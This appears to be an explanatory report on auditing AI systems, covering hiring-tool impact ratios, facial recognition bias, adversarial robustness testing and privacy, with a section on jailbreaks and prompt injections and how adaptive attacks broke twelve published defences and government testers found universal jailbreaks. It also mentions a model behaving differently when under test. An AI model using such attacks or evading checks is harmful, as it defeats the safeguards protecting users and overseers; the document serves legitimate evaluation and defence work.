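The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A tool that rejects 2% of men and 6% of women selects 98% of men and 94% of women, which gives a high impact ratio of 0.96, even though it rejects women three times as often. Gerchick and colleagues had to leave a plagiarism detector and an image-analysis tool out of their calculations because being selected by those tools counted against the applicant.

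The federal rules that New York borrowed from may be withdrawn. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report, the form that supplies the race and sex categories in the city's audits. The city might have to write its own categories, though neither step would repeal Local Law 144.

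### Unknown applicants and small groups

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. DCWP does not allow auditors to infer them, so auditors leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. Suppose the tool also assessed 100 women who did not state their sex. If it rejected them all, it selected 90 of 300 women (30%), compared with 50% of men, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If it selected them all, it selected 190 of 300 women (63.3%), and men are the less selected group, with an impact ratio of 0.50/0.633 = 0.79. The reported 0.90 is therefore compatible with a true ratio below four-fifths for either sex.

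Gerchick and colleagues give the general formula. If the tool selects *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The vendor knows which of the applicants of unknown sex its tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this too. Even with this information, the ratio could still vary widely. Suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100. If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 140/300 divided by 0.50, or 0.93. If the 50 rejected applicants were women and the 50 selected were men, the ratio would be 90/250 divided by 150/250, which is 0.60 again. To narrow the range, the auditor needs some idea of who tends to withhold their sex.

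Chance adds more uncertainty. With 200 women and 200 men, and everyone's sex known, a ratio of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 1.11. With 20 of each, the interval is about 0.47 to 1.73, and selecting two fewer women would lower the ratio from 0.90 to 0.70. With 20,000 of each, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, even though the ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule.

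Low ratios also become more likely as the number of groups grows. The city's audits use seven categories of race and ethnicity, which make 14 groups when combined with sex. If a tool gives every applicant the same 50% chance and each group has 200 applicants, luck will put some groups above 50% and others below it. More often than not, the lowest rate will be less than four-fifths of the highest. A reader who looks for the lowest ratio in the table will therefore often see "adverse impact" from a tool that treats every group the same.

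DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance. It lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some of the noisiest ratios, but Gerchick and colleagues found that it often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants from the results.

### What 116 published audits contain

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching websites for them. They found 44 reports, dated from July 2023 to early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. The percentages below have different denominators.

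| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Used records of real applicants | 75% | Reports |
| Used test data | 16% | Reports |
| Did not make the type of data clear | 9% | Reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Audits |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 23% | Sets of results (such as one tool's results by race) |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% | Audits |
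| Could be below 0.8 if every unknown applicant belonged to the group | 70% | Impact ratios for which the number of unknown applicants was available |
| Could be below 0.8 if unknown applicants were distributed like known ones | 28% | The same impact ratios |

Chance probably produced some of the low ratios behind the 53%, so that figure isn't the share of tools that discriminate. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which involve more and smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone. But in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The 70% is also an extreme case. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the applicants whose group is unknown probably don't all belong to the same one, but they also doubt that these applicants resemble those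 whose group is known.

Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives any two large groups a ratio close to 1 whatever the real tool does. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison.

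Companies nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

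### How pooled results hide gaps

Records of real applicants have a weakness of their own, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers and from unrelated kinds of job. An employer that is using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Suppose the 400 applicants in the earlier example had applied for two different jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower impact ratio |
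|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 (women) |

The pooled result looks acceptable, but both jobs have a ratio well below 0.8.

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model then either recommended each applicant or did not. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also reported pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

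Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. For Black applicants, 17.6% of the remaining positions met this test. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. That left 10.6% of positions, which had received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

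These figures may be too low, since about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the study, states that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The bias could have come from an unrepresentative choice of employees, from the games, or from differences between the mix of people applying and the people in the training data. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, but gaps still appeared in use.

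### Which employers publish, and who checks

In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires covered employers to publish. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance*. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use the same software and correctly reach different answers if one gave the software's score more weight than any other factor and the other did not.

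*Null Compliance* uses its title phrase for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. The published audits are also probably not a fair sample, because an employer that expects bad results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply or to keep its audit private. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

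The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. These were possible failures to comply with the law and do not show that 17 tools were biased. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department.

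DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes DCWP as having more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

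### The case for a simple required number

The impact ratio has advantages as a legal requirement. An auditor can calculate it from counts of applicants and decisions, without seeing the vendor's code or deciding who deserved the job. A fixed formula leaves less room to choose a flattering measure. It also lets outsiders check the work. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their bounds only because the law requires employers to publish the number of applicants whose demographic category is unknown.

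The law also revealed information that regulators would rarely have seen. The EEOC would typically need to pursue a complaint to get such figures, whereas about half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected showed a ratio below 0.8 to anyone who found the page. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for "how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers", which an inspection of training data would not show.

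Most of the failures above came from what auditors put into the ratio and from the lack of consequences, rather than from the ratio itself. Bommasani and colleagues exposed the gaps at pymetrics by applying the same simple measure to one position at a time, and they recommend that regulators and auditors do the same. But splitting the data makes every sample smaller. Positions in the pymetrics data averaged 2,404 applications, while an employer with 40 applicants for a job would get mostly noise. A sensible rule might require separate results wherever the samples are large enough, pooled results elsewhere, and the counts behind both.

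A simple number like the impact ratio is easy to overinterpret. News reports described Local Law 144 as requiring proof that hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", but its audits need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. The impact ratio also compares only how often each group succeeds, so it doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong about a group's members.

### Error rates and the threshold in police facial recognition

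To measure a system's mistakes, testers need to know the correct answers. In facial recognition, they can do this by recruiting volunteers whose identity they know. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports a test of this kind in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The government commissioned the test to examine the Cognitec software that police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with images taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the report in December, police hold about 19 million of these images and run around 25,000 searches a month.

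The laboratory used existing pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, the database contained no other picture of the volunteer, so any match was false. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only matches above a threshold that the operator can change.

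| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

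The columns for false matches show the share of searches that returned at least one wrong person when the database held no picture of the volunteer. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between the rates for Black and White women from about 10 percentage points to 57, but cuts the ratio of those rates from about 100 to 5. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that the disparity grew or that it shrank, depending on the measure. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise. It divides 9.9% by a figure rounded to 0.1%, so rounding alone means it could be anywhere from about 65 to 200, and testing only 60 Black women adds further uncertainty.

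At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, so its false match rate was the same for every group. But it found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. This gap passes the four-fifths rule because 86.9/97.9 is 0.89, which is above 0.8, even though the software missed Black volunteers about six times as often as Asian volunteers.

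One of the laboratory's grounds for considering a system equitable is that the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. At 0.85, for example, false matches occurred in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White women, but the laboratory judged the difference too small to count as significant. A larger group of volunteers might have shown whether it was real.

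Who is falsely matched depends on both the software and the searches police make. The person at risk is someone in the database who resembles the person in the submitted picture. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the top-ranked false candidates were Black women. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match the people police arrest, that share fell to 9%, and White men became the largest group at 29%.

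Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct.

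Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office says only that, at the police setting, the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches and is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the software finds 99% of true matches only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the large gaps appear. The Home Office also says that trained staff review every match, a safeguard the laboratory did not test, and that it has bought a replacement algorithm with no significant differences between groups at suitable settings.

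The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police about their use of data. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before.

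## What makes adversarial testing comprehensive

Adversarial resilience is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone is trying to make it fail. The National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software on ordinary pictures, which shows only how often the software makes mistakes without such interference. Testing can be comprehensive only for a given range of attacks, so testers should start by describing the attacker.

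### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For image classifiers, researchers usually write part of it as a formula. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, use a standard version. The attacker wants the classifier to give a picture the wrong label, and knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and its defences. The attacker can't touch the training data or the weights, but can add a change δ to the picture, as long as

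‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value. An ε of 8/255 then means the attacker may change each value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

This threat model is exact but narrow. Tilting the camera or putting a sticker on a road sign changes many colour values by far more than 8 steps, so a classifier could be perfectly robust by this definition and still fail in either case.

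Text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. A threat model for a language model is therefore mostly a description of the attacker's aims and access. The attacker usually has one of two aims. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text into material the model will read for someone else, so that the model acts against that person's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access from two kinds of black-box access, in which the attacker sees either the numerical scores behind the model's outputs or only the outputs.

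Three kinds of attacker might target the hiring tool from the earlier sections. An applicant wants an interview, gets one try per job and never sees a score. A recruitment agency that files 10,000 applications a year can compare the ones that led to interviews with the ones that didn't. A dishonest employee of the vendor can read the model's weights. A tool that withstands the applicant's attacks may still fail against the employee's.

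### Average, worst-case and certified robustness

Suppose testers have 1,000 pictures and an image classifier. They add random specks to each picture, within the limit, and the classifier labels 970 correctly. This 97% measures average robustness, which is how well the classifier copes with a typical change. They then run an attack that searches for the most damaging change to each picture, and the classifier labels only 600 correctly. This 60% is an estimate of worst-case robustness, which researchers call robust accuracy.

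The 60% may still be too high, because the search can miss changes that make the system fail. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, and there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted changes, too many for any tester to try.

Certified robustness sets a lower limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size would alter the classifier's answer for a particular picture. If the testers can prove this for 350 of the correctly labelled pictures, the true robust accuracy is at least 35%, which places it between 35% and 60%. For the 250 pictures that make up the difference, the testers have neither a successful attack nor a proof.

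Jung and Szyller point out that one counterexample refutes a certificate, but one successful attack does not refute a tested robust accuracy of 60%, because that figure already allows for failures.

Training a classifier to provide certificates can make it less accurate. In Jung and Szyller's experiments, one classifier trained to provide them for changes of up to 8/255 labelled only 36% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 82% to 84% for three classifiers trained to resist attacks without any proof. A second certified classifier labelled 74% correctly, but its certificates measure the size of a change differently and hold only with high probability. A certificate also covers only its threat model, so it would not help with the tilted camera. Such certificates are probably of little use to chatbot buyers at present, because people would first have to agree on what counts as a small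 change to a text.

### The effect of leaving attacks out

Let *R*(*a*) be the share of cases in which a system works properly under attack *a*. The attacks that the testers tried are some of the attacks that the threat model permits, so

lowest *R*(*a*) over the attacks tried ≥ lowest *R*(*a*) over all permitted attacks.

If the testers tried the most damaging attack, the two sides are equal. If they missed it, the left side is the same or higher. Leaving out a class of attacks can therefore make a system look safer than it is, but never less safe.

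Suppose the hiring tool gives the right score in 98% of tests with one class of attack, 95% with another and 40% with a third. Testers who leave out the third will accurately report a worst result of 95%. Even for the first two classes, that figure overstates the tool's resilience if attackers can choose a method for each application. If the two classes succeed on different applications, an attacker with access to both can beat the tool in 7% of cases, reducing its correct scores to 93%.

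Results also depend on the subject tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its experts needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. Measured by time, the safeguards would have looked about 30 times stronger to an auditor who tested only biological misuse than to one who tested only the other content. Language can matter too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark that revealed weaknesses that English-centred benchmarks had missed.

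Many published scores cover only familiar attacks. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests "under common adversarial techniques". This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't cover less common attacks.

The inequality also depends on the testers counting successes correctly. Testers often leave this to another AI model because reading 100,000 answers by hand is impractical. Nasr and colleagues warn that these automatic raters can be manipulated and can make mistakes. A rater that misses successful attacks will inflate the system's score even for attacks that the testers tried.

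### What 3,000 failed attacks show

Suppose testers attack the hiring tool 3,000 times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If one attempt in a thousand worked, the testers would see 3,000 straight failures only about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 0.1%. For any large number of trials *n* with no successes, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

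A limit of 0.1% still allows 1,000 successes in a million uses of the same kind. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a successful attack. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials are rarely independent, either. If the testers wrote 100 attacks and made 30 slight variations of each, the variations may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the testers have effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper limit is 3% rather than 0.1%. Srivastava and colleagues add that a measured success rate applies only to one session and may not be reproducible, so an auditor should probably repeat the whole exercise.

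The biggest problem is that attackers can learn, and more trials of the same kind do not solve it. The calculation treats each attack as a random draw from the testers' collection, but a real attacker may have a different collection and can use each failure to choose the next attempt.

A lock with nine dials of ten digits each has a billion combinations, so 3,000 random guesses will almost certainly fail. But if each dial clicks faintly at the right digit, a burglar who listens can find the combination in at most 90 tries and open the lock every time after that. The testers' limit of 0.1% was correct for random guessing, but it does not apply to this burglar.

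### Twelve defences tested again

A static attack comes from a fixed list, often compiled to defeat older systems. An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence and usually revises it after each failure. Most evidence that defences for language models work has come from tests using static attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of these defences. In the original tests, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work. Some were automated methods that improve an attack by repeated trial, and others came from a public competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power,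 and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% against all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% against one, 100% against the other two |
| A separate filter for inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| A hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | 2 | Every case against one, 76% to 95% against the other |

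The defences had looked much stronger against static attacks. Two of those in the first row let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a standard benchmark. One of the defences trained on known attacks let through a reported 2% on the same benchmark, and the adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%.

The last figure in the table shows how much the threat model matters. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the hidden check, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. The developers of the defence had published a paper about it, so an auditor should surely assume that an attacker knows how the check works.

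On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven, since it set hundreds of people against one program. Still, an auditor who had used only the program would have wrongly reported that nearly a third of these scenarios were safe.

The re-test's percentages don't rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different ones. Nor do they measure the resources an attack requires, since the aim was to find out whether each defence could fail at all. A filter that a well-equipped team can defeat may still stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this. In their view, testing in general can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

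Newer models seem to resist attacks better, but the difference between static and adaptive attacks remains. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on two Claude models, covering 7,826 harmful aims. A panel of three AI models rechecked every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises of a harmful request almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. Readers therefore need to know which kind of attack a score comes from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) helps a little by putting static jailbreak tests and multi-turn tests under separate headings.

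### Robustness canaries

A good attack finds the worst change to a given picture, but robust accuracy is an average over pictures. Jung and Szyller note that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which pictures are easiest to attack, or how easy they are. In November 2026 they proposed looking for these weak spots with canaries, records that testers plant in the training data. They took the idea from privacy audits, where testers use canaries to measure how much a model reveals.

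The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor trains an ordinary model and uses it to find training pictures that a small change would probably push from one label to another.
2. The auditor gives each of these pictures the most plausible wrong label. A picture of a cat might become a "dog".
3. The auditor trains the defended classifier on the altered data and keeps only the canaries whose wrong label it has learned.
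4. The auditor searches for a change, within the usual limit, that makes the classifier go back to the right label. The share of canaries for which this works is the recovery rate.

Jung and Szyller tried this on three defences that train a classifier on deliberately altered pictures. In the results below, canaries made up 1% of the training data and the limit on changes was 8/255.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attacks | Canaries learned | Recovery rate |
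|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The three defences score almost the same on the usual measures, but their recovery rates differ by up to 27 percentage points. With the Madry defence, 61% of the learned canaries had already returned to the correct label at half the maximum permitted change.

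The two certified classifiers never changed a canary's label when the change to the canary was within its certified size. But the certificates were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary pictures. In one classifier, the average certified size fell from 0.449 for ordinary pictures to 0.061 for canaries. In the other, about 4.6% of the canaries had no guarantee.

The canary test pushes a picture from a wrong label back to the right one, the reverse of an ordinary attack, and thousands of correctly labelled pictures pull the classifier in the same direction. Part of the gap between 37% and 91% may reflect this, so the 91% recovery rate does not show that 91% of ordinary attacks on the weakest pictures succeed. The rates for the three defences also come from different sets of canaries, because the Madry classifier learned about two thirds of its canaries and the TRADES classifier learned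 nearly all of its own.

Canaries also require the auditor to retrain the classifier with the company's data and methods, so the result is evidence about the training method and only indirectly about the classifier customers use. Perhaps the best use of canaries for now is to compare training methods that look equally good by the standard measures.

### Government tests of safeguards

Government testers have mostly measured how long it takes an expert to break a system's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of such work. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", one attack that works for a range of forbidden requests. They found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

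The effort required to break AI systems was rising, at least for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The comparison rests on one successful search for each system, and another team might have been faster or slower.

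Progress was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain forbidden requests directly without any jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. General ability was a poor predictor of security. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard ability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (*R*² = 0.097).

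Later results support the same conclusion. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours because the system and the subject both differed.

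The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, so a test of the language model alone would have missed it. For the same reason, an auditor of the hiring tool should also test the software that reads PDFs.

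Money is another possible measure of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the methods and resources they used, but other testers might, so this result doesn't contradict AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested.

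### Five conditions for calling a test comprehensive

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out what any robustness audit should include. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more that two respondents suggested. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but this is fairly weak support because most respondents were under 25 and about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in real audits.

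The requirements are still sensible, and four of the five conditions below come from them. The examples show what an auditor of the hiring tool might write.

| Condition | Specific enough | Too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Applicants who see only the final decision, and agencies that file up to 10,000 applications a year; the vendor's staff are excluded because another review covers them | "Malicious users" |
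| Attack classes covered | Six named classes, including attacks on the PDF software; no tests in languages other than English | "A wide range of attacks" |
| Effort spent | Three specialists for 200 hours in total, with access to the weights and $20,000 of computing | "Extensive testing" |
| Stopping rule | The testers fixed the 200 hours in advance and used them all | "Until the team was satisfied" |
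| Failures reported | Eleven attacks worked; nine failed when repeated after repairs; two still work | "All significant issues were addressed" |

Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to justify whatever they exclude from the scope, and to add methods where one is not enough. If a lack of time or money reduced the testing, the auditor should narrow the conclusion to match. The auditor should also retest each problem after a repair. If the system depends on another company's model or software that the auditor can't examine, the auditor should say so in the conclusion.

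None of the 44 requirements specifies when to stop testing, although that choice can badly distort a result. Suppose one attack in a thousand works against the hiring tool. The vendor's testers count consecutive failed attacks, and whenever an attack succeeds, the vendor makes a useless repair and the count restarts at zero. The testers will reach 3,000 failed attacks in a row after about 19,000 attempts on average. The vendor can then truthfully announce that result, though the tool is no safer than when testing began. A reader could detect this only if the vendor had disclosed the stopping rule and the earlier successful attacks.

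AISI has released optstop, a tool that helps testers decide when to end an evaluation. It continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This makes sense for measuring a success rate on a fixed set of tasks. It is less suitable for a search for new attacks, where the results may be stable only because the testers have run out of ideas. Testers can instead fix a budget in advance, which is cruder but harder to abuse.

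By these standards, AISI's safeguard tests do well on effort, which AISI reports in expert hours. They also have a natural stopping point, the first strong universal jailbreak. But because testing stops there, the hours measure how long it took to find one way past the safeguards, not how many others exist.

An auditor who meets all five conditions can fairly call the testing comprehensive for the stated threat model.

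### From failed attacks to a resilient system

The argument "all known attacks failed, so the system is resilient" needs several premises:

1. The testers ran every known attack, and ran each one well.
2. They would have noticed if an attack had succeeded.
3. Attacks that nobody has tried would fail too.
4. The system in use will behave like the one they tested.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because testers who copy an attack from a paper without adapting it to the defence have not tested that defence properly. This is roughly what went wrong in the original tests of the 12 defences. The second premise depends on the raters. The fourth can fail after an update, or if the model behaves differently when under test.

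The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence is against it. AISI's expert broke the better-defended of the two systems in seven hours of work by inventing an attack. Testers who had only the published attacks might well have found nothing and called the system resilient.

Somebody defending the argument could weaken the third premise to say that most attackers will use known attacks. This is quite plausible, because copying is much easier than inventing. Whether it is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If one applicant in 100,000 tricks the hiring tool, somebody gets an interview they didn't deserve. But the consequences could be terrible if even one user in 100,000 gets working instructions for a biological weapon.

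Bounded claims, such as "Three specialists with full access failed to manipulate the scores in 200 hours", avoid most of these problems. Such a result doesn't show that the tool would withstand a longer attack, but an employer can use it to choose between two tools, and a vendor can use it to check whether a new version is worse than the last. That much resistance may also be enough to deter attackers who have little to gain. AISI argues that even imperfect safeguards on the most capable systems can delay misuse and give society time to prepare.

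A bound on a system's failure rate is useful only if it comes from tests by serious attackers. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A report that none of 5,000 standard attacks worked could therefore reassure a buyer about a product that new attacks would easily break.

These bounds can also go out of date. The 10-minute break in AISI's comparison was quick because the weakness was already public, and an attack that took seven hours of expert work could take minutes once published. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to reassess a system when new attack methods appear and when the system itself changes. That might add a few days of testing a year for a hiring tool, but thousands of people look for jailbreaks in a popular chatbot, so its auditor might barely finish one assessment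 before the next was due.

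## What it means for privacy protections to hold in a simulated attack

In a report, "privacy protections held" may refer to any of four protections, and a system can have one without the others.

| Protection | How it could fail for the hiring tool | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Secure handling of records | An employee of the vendor copies the 100,000 applications | Inspect the software, access rights and logs |
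| Anonymity | Somebody recognises an applicant in records without names | Try to match the records with other data |
| Resistance to membership inference | Somebody works out from the model that Sofia's application was in the training data | Guess which records were in the data |
| Resistance to extraction | A language model trained on the applications completes a passage from Sofia's covering letter | Prompt the model with the start of a training text |

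Removing names from the data may not protect against attacks on the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) cites medical models that memorised rare patients' profiles even though the data had been rigorously de-identified.

Membership in a training dataset can itself be sensitive. It could tell Sofia's current employer that she applied elsewhere, and membership in a dataset of HIV patients reveals a diagnosis. Auditors also test for membership because it is the least an attacker could learn. If nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, nobody can extract that record from the model. But a model that resists extraction can still fail the membership test, because an attacker may be able to tell that Sofia's application was in the data without recovering any of its text.

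### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Here the computation is the training of the hiring tool. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Let *D* be the 100,000 applications and *D*′ the same file without Sofia's. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record, in either order, and for every set *S* of possible models,

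P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ.

If ε and δ are both 0, Sofia's application makes no difference to the model. If ε is 1, her application can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7, and if ε is 8, by at most about 2,981. δ allows for a small probability of a larger leak, and researchers often set it at about one in 100,000.

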